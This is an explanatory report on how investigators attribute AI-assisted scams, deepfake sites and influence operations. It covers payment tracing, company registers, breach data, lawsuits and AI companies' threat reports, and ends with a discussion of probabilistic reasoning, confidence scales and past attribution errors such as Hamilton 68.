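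The rule can fail when payments are mixed. In a CoinJoin, strangers combine their payments in one transaction and each signs only their own part. If transaction 3 was a CoinJoin, M and N may belong to people who have nothing to do with the scam, yet the analyst has added both addresses, and every address already linked to them, to the scammer's cluster. Analysts try to identify and exclude CoinJoins, for example by looking for many payments of equal size. Other mixing services take in coins from many customers and pay out different coins, so the ledger contains no direct link between a deposit and the matching withdrawal.

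Shared wallets cause a different error. An exchange often pools its customers' coins and spends them together. An investigator applying the rule would correctly conclude that one party controls the addresses, but that party is the exchange, and the coins could belong to any of its customers.

The rule also rarely applies on the Ethereum and Tron networks, where a transaction normally has only one paying address. Analysts there have to rely on weaker clues, such as several addresses sending money to the same deposit address at an exchange.

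Bellingcat connected Clothoff with DrawNudes through a shared payment account. Customers of either service who chose to pay in cryptocurrency were sent to the same account on Coinbase, a large exchange, under the name "ClothOffAI". This is better evidence of a business connection than similar web design, because anyone can copy a design but few people would send their income to a competitor. To identify the account holder, Bellingcat would have needed the name from Coinbase.

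### Adverts, hosting and logins

Scammers who advertise also need an account with the advertising platform. Outsiders see the name of the page that placed the advert and sometimes a location, while the platform has the payment card and the login records.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *The Sources and Response to Scams Using AI and Fake News Websites* shows how little public information about advertisers can reveal. It describes a network of pages that advertised scams to Canadians and grew from just over 40 known pages to 83 in a week. Nearly 40% of the advertisers gave no location, and none claimed to be in Canada. The rest most often listed the United States, Ukraine or Vietnam, but scam advertisers may lie about their location.

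Hosting records were no more helpful. Eleven of the 14 linked websites were served from California through Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between a website and its visitors and hides the site's real server, so the records showed Cloudflare's location rather than the scammers'. Several sites displayed fake news only to visitors with Canadian internet addresses and harmless pages to everyone else, so an investigator elsewhere might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

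Login services can also link sites to each other. A developer who wants a "Sign in with Google" button must register with Google and receives an identification number, which appears in the web address of the login page. If two sites use the same number, somebody probably registered them together. Google also has the developer's account details, which outsiders can't see, though a developer can register under a false name.

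Platforms don't always use the identifying information they have. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported in September 2026 that one company had let a network of "identifiable bad actors" run thousands of adverts for deepfake nudes. That June, Apple and Google removed 43 apps that Indicator had flagged.

App stores hold particularly useful records, because a developer needs a publisher account to list an app. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that tried to stop the stores from connecting its apps. The studio built more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and used Claude to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio targeted users in the United States, who had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting after they used up their allowance.

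The studio mixed real people in with the AI personas, about one for every three, to make video calls and follow users on social media. It paid them per message, call or follow. Another company's AI model suggested their replies.

Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play with an AI companion, so Anthropic couldn't have recognised the fraud from the chats alone. The developers' own documents were better evidence, because they described a component that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app, and a payment page that the studio could hide during the review. These features are strong evidence of intent, since an honest developer has no reason to detect reviewers. The developers had also given parts of the code different names in each app to defeat the stores' similarity checks.

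Anthropic banned the accounts and published app names, domains and a server address. It privately gave the publishers' identities to Apple and Google. The public can therefore check that the apps existed and search for related ones, but does not have the studio's name.

### "Date Bait" and "False Witness"

OpenAI's February 2026 report covers two scams that the company traced to Cambodia. One of them, "Date Bait", is the romance scam with the flirtatious AI receptionist mentioned earlier. The scammers bought social media adverts for an escort service called "Klub Romantis" and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The receptionist sent each man to Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code.

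A "mentor" then persuaded him to pay for a series of tasks, such as buying a VIP card or supporting a woman in a competition. The scammers called the last and largest payment the "kill". In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct an invented data error. OpenAI converts this to $12,000, but the sum is worth about $1,200, so it seems to have added a zero.

OpenAI judged that the activity "very likely" came from Cambodia. A few users told ChatGPT they worked in scams there. Others asked it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, which fits public reports of Chinese-led scam centres in Cambodia. The languages alone would also fit a centre in another country, so the users' statements are better evidence. OpenAI may also have had connection records, but it described none.

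The scammers had ChatGPT analyse their accounts and write daily reports with an estimated "kill" value for each target. According to the information they entered, they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure. Its statement that the scam was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month" therefore deserves some caution, especially because a target who is still chatting may never pay. Banks and digital wallet companies could check the income, because the victims paid through them.

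In "False Witness", the recovery scam mentioned earlier, the scammers posed as at least six law firms, sometimes using the same invented lawyer at several of them. One website impersonated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The scammers said victims would pay nothing until they got their money back, then asked for a 15% "service fee" or a deposit. They also used ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

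Outsiders could establish that the firms were fake. OpenAI found no state bar licences for them, and their street addresses didn't appear to exist. That evidence doesn't link them to Cambodia, though. OpenAI again used "very likely" for that link, but the only support it published was that the case fitted reports about scam centres there. The scammers' messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

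The scammers asked victims for cryptocurrency and a screenshot of each payment. A victim who kept the payment details could give investigators an address, and they might then use the common-input rule to find other victims. OpenAI published no payment addresses. It banned the accounts in both cases and reported no arrests.

### Workers who can't leave

Investigators may find that the person who typed a scam message is also a victim. Recruiters in South-East Asia advertise ordinary office jobs and then hold the applicants in guarded compounds, where bosses take their passports and force them to defraud strangers under threat of violence. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be in this situation. In a 2025 report that OpenAI cites, Amnesty International identified more than 50 such compounds in Cambodia.

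Chat logs are poor evidence of whether a worker is free to leave. The "Date Bait" user who gave their occupation as "scammer" was asking about tax, which suggests they had an income. But some captives receive wages, and some workers who came willingly later find they can't leave. Without evidence either way, an investigator can say that someone at a particular place sent the messages, but should leave open whether that person did so willingly.

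The people responsible are those who set the targets, control the compound and receive the money. In "Date Bait", the translated instructions and performance reports suggest that the workers had Chinese-speaking supervisors, although supervisors may also be employees. Payment records are more likely than the workers' accounts to lead to the owners, because workers may be using shared computers and logins that somebody else bought.

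### The companies behind Clothoff

A business has to pass G2A's verification to sell on its marketplace. One of the sellers that took money for Clothoff listed a company in Delaware, and Bellingcat found that the company's chief executive was an entrepreneur in Spain. The second seller listed a company in New Zealand, and the public register there listed the same entrepreneur as the owner of 96 of its 100 shares. According to their LinkedIn profile, the entrepreneur was also on the board of a game-key shop whose website had once listed a company that appeared on DrawNudes.

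The entrepreneur led the first seller's company and owned nearly all of the second seller's company. This is good evidence that businesses connected to the entrepreneur handled Clothoff's payments, but it doesn't show whether those businesses owned Clothoff or sold it a payment service. Neither the entrepreneur nor the Delaware company replied to Bellingcat.

Other companies appeared only in the small print of the websites. Bellingcat's researchers looked them up in public registers, then searched social media for people who matched the owner's name, age and country. They found a Latvian who had moved to Thailand, a Ukrainian behind another British company, and the owner of a Florida company that DrawNudes began to list during the investigation. The Florida owner had also registered businesses in concrete, prayer beads and pet toys. None of the three replied. The researchers couldn't access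 the register in the United Arab Emirates, so they couldn't find out who owned a company named on three of the payment sites.

In an interview published by Indicator, a Bellingcat researcher demonstrates this method using domain records and OpenCorporates, a database of company registers. The method works well for finding the person named on the paperwork. But registration agents and virtual offices let people set up companies with very little scrutiny, and the owner on paper may be a stand-in.

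A site may also use a company's name without permission. Clothoff's main site listed an Estonian company whose owner didn't reply to Bellingcat before publication. In February 2025, the owner wrote to Bellingcat that Clothoff was using the company's name without permission and that the company had never owned the sites or taken money from their users. The owner also claimed to have helped The Guardian identify the people responsible. Bellingcat added the reply to its article.

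The denial is plausible. Anyone who runs a website can put another company's name at the bottom, and people in this network repeatedly made false claims. The Delaware company falsely claimed to be a partner of G2A. A related gaming site listed an affiliate of the accounting firm Ernst & Young that had no connection to the site. Clothoff's supposed chief executive gave an interview to an AI blog, with a portrait that appeared to be AI-generated. A name on such a site is worth investigating, but it needs support from a record that the operators couldn't write themselves. Bellingcat published no such payment record for the Estonian company.

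Bellingcat's questions immediately led G2A to suspend the sellers, the skin-trading site Skinsback to close Clothoff's account, and Patreon to suspend an account that collected money for Undress. G2A also said it was reporting the sellers to the authorities. Accounts or pages on PayPal, Stripe and Shopify also stopped working. But the operators had built their payment system to survive such losses, and Clothoff was advertising for more dealers. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the companies and unnamed people behind 16 nudify websites. The defendants included the Florida company and one of the British ones.

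### Old accounts and MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes was probably the best-known site for sexual deepfakes. It opened in 2018 and had about 12 million monthly users by late 2023. Members shared videos of celebrities and private individuals and could pay one another for custom ones. In May 2025 Bellingcat, the Danish newspaper Politiken, the Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet and the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a hospital pharmacist in Ontario was a major figure behind it.

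They traced the pharmacist mainly through an online footprint that went back years and connected several online personas to one person (Bellingcat, 2025). Old accounts are often useful because people open them before they have anything to hide. Someone who is careful with a site's administrator account today may forget that they used the same name or email address on a hobby forum ten years ago.

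Data breaches make such connections easier to find. A leaked user database may contain email addresses, usernames, passwords and internet addresses. An investigator can search for an email address from the suspicious site and see where else its owner registered. If two email addresses share a long, unusual password, the same person probably uses both. A shared password like "123456" is not evidence of a connection because so many people use it. Academic labs give little weight to popular links for the same reason.

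Even people who know the risk can make this mistake. LeakedSource sold access to billions of stolen logins until police reportedly seized its servers in January 2017. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that some of the same stolen databases might have exposed its main owner.

Breached data can also be misleading. Many sites never check that new users own the email addresses they enter, criminals sell lists that combine several breaches and contain errors, and family members share accounts. Investigators should have several independent matches before linking an account to a real name.

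The journalists also did traditional reporting. According to 404 Media, CBC's podcast about the case includes stakeouts and visits to hospitals. Work like this can confirm that the person behind the old accounts lives at a certain address and does a certain job. Investigators are most likely to confuse that person with someone of the same name when making this link. Bellingcat's founder said people were deleting their online footprint, but the team had already archived it.

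The site closed days before the investigation appeared. Michigan Public's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes a homepage notice attributing the closure to data loss and a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service. Bellingcat's founder thought the closure was related to the investigation because it came soon after reporters had approached the pharmacist. The timing supports this, but both explanations could be true, and nobody has identified the provider. The site had stayed open for another year after a Dutch newspaper contacted the pharmacist about it in 2024.

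The pharmacist's hospital employer put them on leave, and they reportedly left soon afterwards. Politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands called for their extradition. The Ontario College of Pharmacists has referred the case to a discipline hearing but has not announced a date. It alleges that the pharmacist "operated and/or posted to" the site between about January 2018 and May 2025. Because of the "and/or", the regulator could prove its allegation without proving that the pharmacist ran the site. In Australia, a court ordered a prolific former user of the site to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of women there.

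### Lawsuits and seizures

A court can order a payment company or web host to name a customer, while journalists can only ask. Microsoft used such orders against Storm-2139, its name for a group that broke into other people's accounts on Microsoft's AI service with stolen login details. The group sold access to the accounts, along with tools and instructions for getting around the safety controls. Its customers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

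In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unknown people in a federal court in Virginia. American courts allow a plaintiff to sue unidentified people as "John Does" and name them later. Until then, the plaintiff can ask for subpoenas, which are orders to hand over records, and for control of websites used in the scheme. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the group's business.

The lawsuit also produced useful leads. After the court made the case public in January 2025, people in the group's chat channels speculated about who the John Does were, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed the lawyers and blamed others. They had an obvious reason to shift the blame, so Microsoft needed other records to test their claims.

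In February 2025 Microsoft amended its complaint to name four alleged developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names because of possible criminal investigations. A civil court can't send anyone to prison, but Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

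Few victims of deepfakes or fraud could afford such a lawsuit, so they mostly depend on public prosecutors. Prosecutors can close a service before they know who runs it. In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced the court-ordered seizure of the domains of 12 sites that had used the faces and bodies of 1,200 people, while the investigations continued (*Manhattan D.A.'s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The seizure takes away the sites' addresses, but operators who are still free can buy new ones.

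Criminal charges require identifying a specific person, as in the case of OnlyFake, a website that used AI to produce fake identity documents. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that a federal judge in Manhattan considered the year its Ukrainian operator had already spent in jail enough punishment.

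## How evidence becomes a judgement

An investigator who has a company filing, a repeated phrase and a log of prompts still has to decide what they prove together. Many people do this by instinct. More explicit methods still require judgement, but they let others see exactly which step they disagree with.

### Sorting the evidence

Pamment and Smith wrote their framework for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats such as covert propaganda. They sort evidence by what it concerns. Technical evidence consists of digital traces, behavioural evidence covers the operators' methods, and contextual evidence covers a campaign's content, its political setting and who stands to gain. They also sort evidence by who holds it. Anyone can get open evidence, companies hold proprietary evidence, and governments hold classified evidence.

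*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the framework's creators and several others, tests the framework on Russian campaigns. The table follows the version in that paper.

| | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Domain owners, server addresses, business ties | Posting, sharing and following | Stories, language, politics, who benefits |
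| **Proprietary** | A platform's internal records | The same, in more detail | The same, plus links to earlier takedowns |
| **Classified** | Intercepted signals; company data obtained by warrant | Intercepted signals, human sources | Secret political assessments |

The framework adds a legal and ethical assessment of whether blaming someone is proportionate and what the consequences might be. This affects whether to publish an attribution, but not whether it is true. A platform that fears losing access to a market may stay silent about an operator it has identified, so its silence is poor evidence that nobody was responsible.

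The study of influence operations took its ideas about attribution from cybersecurity, where technical evidence matters most because hacking groups have recognisable tools. Pamment and Smith argue that in influence operations the most visible evidence is behavioural and contextual, and that it is hard to separate the person who started a story from the people who repeated it. The 2026 test compares a hacker's tools to a painter's brushstrokes and warns that the habits of propagandists are often too generic to identify anyone. Technical evidence still needs support from behavioural and contextual evidence to justify high confidence.

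Prompts don't fit neatly into this scheme, which predates AI companies' regular threat reports. A prompt written in Russian that asks for English posts with no trace of Russian is a record on a company's server, an example of the operator's method and a clue to the motive. An analyst filling in the table could easily enter it three times, even though it is one piece of evidence.

### The test on Russian campaigns

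The 2026 test mostly used data from Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications. Its cases included sanctions evasion by the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, networks of Telegram channels, an invented clash between Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers, and false claims that Poland wanted to annex western Ukraine. Smith, Pamment and colleagues examined a campaign about corruption in the most depth. They concluded with high confidence that the Russian state's role in it ranged from "state-shaped" to "state-coordinated".

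Terms like these come from a scale by the security scholar Jason Healey. In a state-shaped campaign, outsiders do the work with some government support. In a state-coordinated one, the government also guides them, for example by suggesting targets or timing. A range on this scale is much more informative than "Kremlin-backed" because the scale's terms are defined.

The test shows that investigators can use the framework to set out a case, but not how often they would blame the wrong country. This is because the researchers already treated every campaign as Russian, and most of the data came from a government at war with Russia. A harder test would include similar campaigns by other operators and not tell the analysts who ran each one.

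The test also distinguishes four grades of attribution. The least specific identifies only the country where the people responsible are located. The second connects them to an organisation, without establishing that they acted on its orders. The third connects the organisation to a government, perhaps through a contract. The most specific identifies the individuals, their employer and the authority they worked under.

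Most of these grades appear in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). It links one network, which targeted Nigeria and South Africa, to no one more specific than "actors in Iran". In another case, it reports suspected ties to the former Internet Research Agency for only some of the Russian individuals involved. It attributes a network active before Armenia's June 2026 election to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. It traces a pro-Ukrainian network to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria, but an operator's nationality doesn't establish a government's involvement.

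### Competing explanations for a think tank

The International Burke Institute presents itself as an "expert community" in Tel Aviv. Its main product is an index that purportedly measures the sovereignty of nearly 200 countries. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described a group of banned ChatGPT accounts whose users had promoted the institute, and said the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia.

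Analysis of competing hypotheses, which the Citizen Lab used on the PRISONBREAK network, is a good way to examine this claim. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, then the evidence, including anything expected but missing. For each item, the analyst asks how surprising it would be under each explanation.

The analyst sets aside evidence that is equally expected under every explanation, however striking it looks, and then tries to rule explanations out. The best explanation is the one with the least serious evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence in its favour. Finally, the analyst identifies the few items the conclusion depends on and what new evidence would change it.

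There are at least three explanations for the Burke Institute. People in Russia may have built and run it. A real Israeli institute may have hired people in Russia to promote it. Or Russian speakers in Israel, where there are many, may have run all of it. The ratings below are this report's judgement of the published evidence, not OpenAI's.

| Evidence | Built and run from Russia | Real institute, promoters in Russia | Run by Russian speakers in Israel |
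|---|---|---|---|
| Users wrote prompts in Russian | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| They connected through VPNs | Expected | Expected | Possible |
| They told ChatGPT to hide signs of Russian | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| The website mentions "the Svetofor coalition" | Expected | Possible | Expected |
| 34 of 36 sampled articles were copies | Expected | Hard to explain | Possible |
| Listed experts had never heard of the institute | Expected | Hard to explain | Possible |
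| A user wanted Russian summaries of political Telegram channels | Expected | Possible | Possible |
| Real people in Israel may have represented it | Possible | Expected | Expected |

The prompts in Russian would be just as likely under all three explanations, so they don't help to choose between them. The VPNs help a little, because OpenAI blocks access from Russia but not from Israel. Users in Israel wouldn't have needed a VPN to get access, though many people use VPNs for privacy.

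"Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The article was about Germany's former "traffic-light coalition", named after its parties' colours, and the best explanation for the word is that a machine translation left it untranslated. This suggests that a speaker of a Slavic language wrote the original, but it doesn't show where they wrote it, since a Russian speaker could live in Tel Aviv, for example.

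The copied articles are better evidence that the institute was fake than that it was Russian. OpenAI sampled articles linked to the institute's supposed experts, so its figure for copied articles doesn't cover the whole website. One article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist, which is hard to explain if the site was an honest library of other people's work. Some of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reports that the site credited one of the real authors after OpenAI published its findings.

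The index is a weaker clue than it seems. According to Šlerka's *International Burke Institute* (2026), it ranks Russia a flattering fourth, but behind the United States, China and Switzerland. Meta found that the operators used the index to argue that other countries were losing sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the EU, and a high American score could support that argument. Someone with a sincere but odd theory of sovereignty might also have produced the index.

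The Telegram channels are more useful evidence. One ChatGPT user made logos for about a dozen of them, aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. Another wrote German posts for one of these channels, which criticised Ukraine and called for better relations with Russia. An agency with several clients might do this work, but it would be unusual for someone promoting a genuine Israeli think tank. A false flag is also possible in principle, but an operator trying to frame Russia would have little reason to tell ChatGPT to remove signs of Russian.

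The combined evidence makes the first explanation the most likely. The second can be true only if the "real" institute was itself dishonest about its experts and articles. The third is harder to dismiss using public evidence. The main argument against it is that OpenAI and Meta both traced users to Russia with records that outsiders can't see.

### What OpenAI left open

OpenAI found online traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and when submitting articles, but it could not determine how they were connected to the institute or to the users in Russia. They might have been knowing partners, the institute's actual founders, or recruits who believed in it, like the local staff of the Social Research Center. Payment records or messages between the two groups could show which is true. Without such evidence, treating these people as operators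 is unjustified.

OpenAI's records are also limited because its models didn't write the articles on the institute's website, and the activity it disrupted was mostly social media posts promoting the site. The logs are therefore direct evidence of who promoted the institute but only indirect evidence of who ran it. The website administrators' login records would be much better evidence of who ran the institute.

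Meta investigated after OpenAI shared information with it, and removed seven Facebook accounts, nine pages and eight Instagram accounts. It found links to "actors in Russia" but named no organisation. The network had spent about $6,400 on adverts, paid for mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. The operators had also posted fake papers under invented authors' names on real academic hosting sites. The pages and the Instagram accounts each had only about 200 followers.

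The institute denied the accusation. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation* quotes its reply to a story in the French newspaper Le Monde. The institute said that it operated in Israel by choice, published original research and kept an open library "with full source attribution". It also argued that other people's use of its work doesn't prove coordination. That argument is fair, since anyone can share a link to a think tank, but even though it is the strongest part of the reply, it doesn't explain the food scientist. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that the reply was unsigned and didn't address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner. The institute lists no founder or leader.

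A leaked plan attributed to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm behind the Doppelgänger campaign, may also point to a sponsor or contractor. *Projects 2026*, published on Khodorkovsky's blog, translates the plan, which includes a think tank with an English website and mentions work on concealing it. This resembles the Burke Institute, but it would also resemble many fake think tanks. Meta named the agency in other cases in the same report but not in this one, so for now the resemblance is only a reason to investigate further.

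### How much each clue adds

The table of explanations treats "possible" as one category, although some possible things are much less likely than others. Bayes' rule is a way to account for this. In its odds form, the rule for a claim *H* and three clues is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E_1,E_2,E_3)}{P(\bar H\mid E_1,E_2,E_3)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)}\times\frac{P(E_1\mid H)}{P(E_1\mid\bar H)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid H)}{P(E_2\mid\bar H)}\times\frac{P(E_3\mid H)}{P(E_3\mid\bar H)}$$

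Here $\bar H$ means the claim is false. The first fraction on the right is the odds that the claim is true before seeing the clues. Each of the others is a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the clue would appear if the claim were true with how often it would appear if the claim were false. A clue with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds of this claim. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent once we know whether the claim is true.

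Suppose an investigator suspects that an agency known for fake news sites also runs a new one. The investigator first puts the chance at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and then finds three clues. All the numbers are invented.

| Clue | Chance if the agency runs the site | Chance if someone else does | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tracking code as the agency's sites | 80% | 8% | 10 |
| Same spelling mistake in the page footer | 60% | 10% | 6 |
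| Registered on the same day as one of them | 45% | 15% | 3 |

If the clues are independent, the new odds are

$$\frac{1}{9}\times10\times6\times3=20$$

Odds of 20 to 1 mean a probability of about 95%, which most people would call a strong case.

But a stranger may have copied one of the agency's pages as a template, and the copy would include both the tracking code and the spelling mistake. Once the investigator has found the code, the mistake is no longer much of a surprise. The correct ratio for the second clue is therefore

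$$\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,H)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\bar H)}$$

Suppose that among sites with the tracking code, the mistake appears on 72% of those the agency runs and 60% of those it doesn't. The ratio falls from 6 to 1.2. If the registration date is still independent of the other two clues, the odds become

$$\frac{1}{9}\times10\times1.2\times3=4$$

The probability is now 80%. The investigator has the same three clues, but the chance of blaming the wrong agency has risen from about one in 21 to one in five.

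The starting odds matter just as much, for the same reason that detectors produce many false alarms when fake accounts are rare. If the investigator had started with a 1% chance, the three clues would raise it to about 65% if treated as independent, but to only 27% after the correction. An investigator who picked the agency from a list of a hundred equally plausible ones should start near 1%. One already following a good tip can start higher, but mustn't count the tip again as a fourth clue.

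Investigators rarely know these percentages, and a precise result from guessed numbers can look more scientific than it is. They can still ask whether one ordinary event would produce several of their clues at once. In the Burke case, a single Russian speaker would explain the prompts in Russian, the word "svetofor" and the request to hide signs of Russian, so the three clues together are not much stronger evidence than any one of them. The Citizen Lab's table on PRISONBREAK had the same problem.

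### Confidence in one claim at a time

Anthropic graded its claims separately in a case it calls GTG-14022 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group). A user in China had Claude act as a "public opinion analyst" for the government and turn 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into briefings on dissidents, minorities and activists.

Anthropic had high confidence that two clusters of accounts belonged to the same actor, but only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor working for government clients. This difference makes sense because the clusters shared infrastructure, which bears directly on whether one actor controlled both, while a contractor and an official might write the same briefings for the same readers and so are harder to tell apart. Some of the briefings recommended action that only a state could take, which suggests they were written for government readers but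 doesn't show who employed the writer.

In another case, GTG-14010, a user working in Chinese used Claude to track Uyghurs in Syria and try to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units. Anthropic judged with low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it. The user had drafted tenders and brochures for surveillance products aimed at government offices, as a contractor would. But the user also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang. Only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage, so the user could have been an officer or a contractor who reports to one.

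Anthropic's "low confidence" applied only to the choice between a contractor and a state body. The company described the operation itself as aligned with the Chinese government without stating a confidence level. A headline saying that Anthropic had "low confidence in Chinese involvement" would be wrong, as would one that applied the high confidence from GTG-14022 to the whole case.

### What "likely" means

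OpenAI mostly uses probability terms, but its report on the Burke Institute doesn't define "very likely". Other organisations publish scales for such terms. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the American spy agencies' standards for written analysis, and the British government has a "probability yardstick" for intelligence assessments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a scale for scientific findings.

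| Scale | "Likely" | The next stronger term |
|---|---|---|
| American intelligence | 55–80% | "Very likely", 80–95% |
| British intelligence | 55–75% | "Highly likely", 80–90% |
| IPCC | 66–100% | "Very likely", 90–100% |

Between one in 20 and one in five "very likely" claims should turn out to be wrong on the American scale, and no more than one in ten on the IPCC's. If OpenAI uses the words as American intelligence agencies do, its confidence that the Burke accounts came from Russia could be as low as the 80% in the invented example. Readers can't tell whether it does, and they can't check whether OpenAI's past "very likely" claims were right as often as they should have been, because the truth about most campaigns never becomes public.

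Readers can also miss differences between claims when words like "likely" are undefined. For the electricity posts, OpenAI used "likely" both for the accounts' Chinese origin and for the claim that their users worked for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. The second claim is far more specific and nearly implies the first, so it should be less probable. Both could still be "likely" on the American scale, at 79% and 56% for example, but a reader who sees the same word twice will probably assume the claims are equally well supported.

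In American intelligence, a probability describes how likely a claim is, while confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. An analyst may think it 70% likely that a contractor ran a campaign but have low confidence in that figure because it depends on a single source. The directive tells analysts not to put both kinds of term in the same sentence, since readers confuse them. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's "high confidence" is stronger than OpenAI's "very likely". Companies could fix much of this by publishing a scale and grading each claim separately. The 2026 test of Pamment and Smith's framework similarly recommends that investigators state their confidence ranges and the gaps in their evidence.

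### When a second attribution counts

A second organisation's agreement strengthens an attribution only if that organisation could have reached a different conclusion. Many of the research reports that Pamment and Smith reviewed would probably have named the same culprit as the platforms even if the platforms had been wrong, since Twitter's internal data was a source for 66% of the attributions and Facebook's for 59%.

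Coverage of the Burke Institute's Russian connection has the same weakness. Most news stories about the institute repeated OpenAI's finding, so ten of them are no better evidence than one. But some reporters also did their own checks. Quiroz-Gutierrez contacted a listed professor who said she had no connection with the institute, and Šlerka's newsroom got a similar answer from a vice rector in Brno. These replies are independent evidence that the institute misused people's names, but they don't show whether its operators were in Russia.

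Meta's finding adds real support for the Russian origin of the accounts it removed, though less than if it had found them without help. OpenAI told Meta where to look, and Meta's investigators knew which country to expect. But Meta has its own login and payment records, which could have pointed somewhere other than Russia. Neither company's records appear to explain the role of the people in Israel.

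Anthropic's case against the surveillance vendor S2T arguably rests on more independent evidence. In February 2023 Forbidden Stories described an S2T brochure from leaked Colombian military files. In June 2026 Anthropic banned the user who was building a similar platform with Claude. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group, such as clerical, military or youth. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts.

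Anthropic says that its findings "independently corroborate" the earlier investigation. The two draw on different records, a sales brochure from a Colombian leak and prompts typed three years later, so a clerical error in one wouldn't carry over to the other. The strength of the corroboration depends on how Anthropic linked the account to S2T. If registration details or uploaded documents named the company, the match with the brochure is strong confirmation. But if investigators recognised the company mainly because the platform resembled the brochure, they can't use the same resemblance to confirm it. Anthropic doesn't explain which of these happened.

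The match also covers only part of what Forbidden Stories described. According to the brochure, S2T's customers could use fake accounts to enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, collect lists of members and then try to break into people's devices. Anthropic caught the platform while it was still a pilot, and saw the profiling and the fake accounts. It found no evidence that anyone had used the later stages against real targets, and could not confirm that they worked as advertised.

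## How attributions go wrong

In many wrong attributions, the evidence is accurate but doesn't support the conclusion someone drew from it. The accounts did share the same links, for example, or the websites did run on the same software. The table sorts these mistakes by the step that fails.

| Mistake | What the investigator found | What doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users in the cluster | Accounts spread an operation's links and slogans | The operator controls those accounts |
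| Contractor taken for sponsor | A company ran the campaign | The company wanted it for its own purposes |
| Agreement taken for control | Posts favour a party or government | That party or government ordered them |
| Shared tools taken for common ownership | Two campaigns use the same software, server or payment channel | One group owns both |
| Planted evidence | Traces point to a well-known culprit | The culprit left them |
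| Repetition taken for confirmation | Many reports name the same culprit | Each author investigated independently |

Investigators seldom find out whether their attributions were right. But in a few cases, leaked documents, court filings or participants later revealed at least part of the truth.

### The secret list behind Hamilton 68

In August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched Hamilton 68, a public dashboard showing the hashtags, topics and links that about 600 Twitter accounts were tweeting most. Journalists and politicians often treated the results as a record of what "Russian bots" were doing, but the alliance never published the list of accounts, so outsiders couldn't check who was on it.

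The alliance explained its method in *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard*. Its researchers started with users who spread disinformation in step with the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, users who were openly pro-Russian, and apparent bots that boosted other accounts. They used these to identify networks of thousands of accounts. They scored each account on how much it interacted with the rest of its network and how much of its activity stayed within that network, then kept the accounts that most resembled the ones they had started with.

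A Russian government employee and an American who sincerely likes RT could get the same score. The alliance acknowledged from the start that Russia did not directly control all the accounts and that some users might not know they were part of a pro-Russian network.

It also estimated that the list was "at least 98 percent accurate", meaning that at most 12 accounts might not be relevant. But an authentic American who constantly shared Russian state media counted as relevant, so the 98% figure did not measure how many accounts were Russian or automated.

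Twitter was better placed to check because it had the accounts' private records. Its staff knew which accounts were on the list and concluded that they were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots", according to internal messages published in The Twitter Files in January 2023. Yoel Roth, the company's head of trust and safety, wanted to threaten to release the list if the alliance didn't. The Washington Times (2023) reported that he complained that real people had been "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse". Some colleagues were wary of confronting a politically connected group, and the finding remained internal for years.

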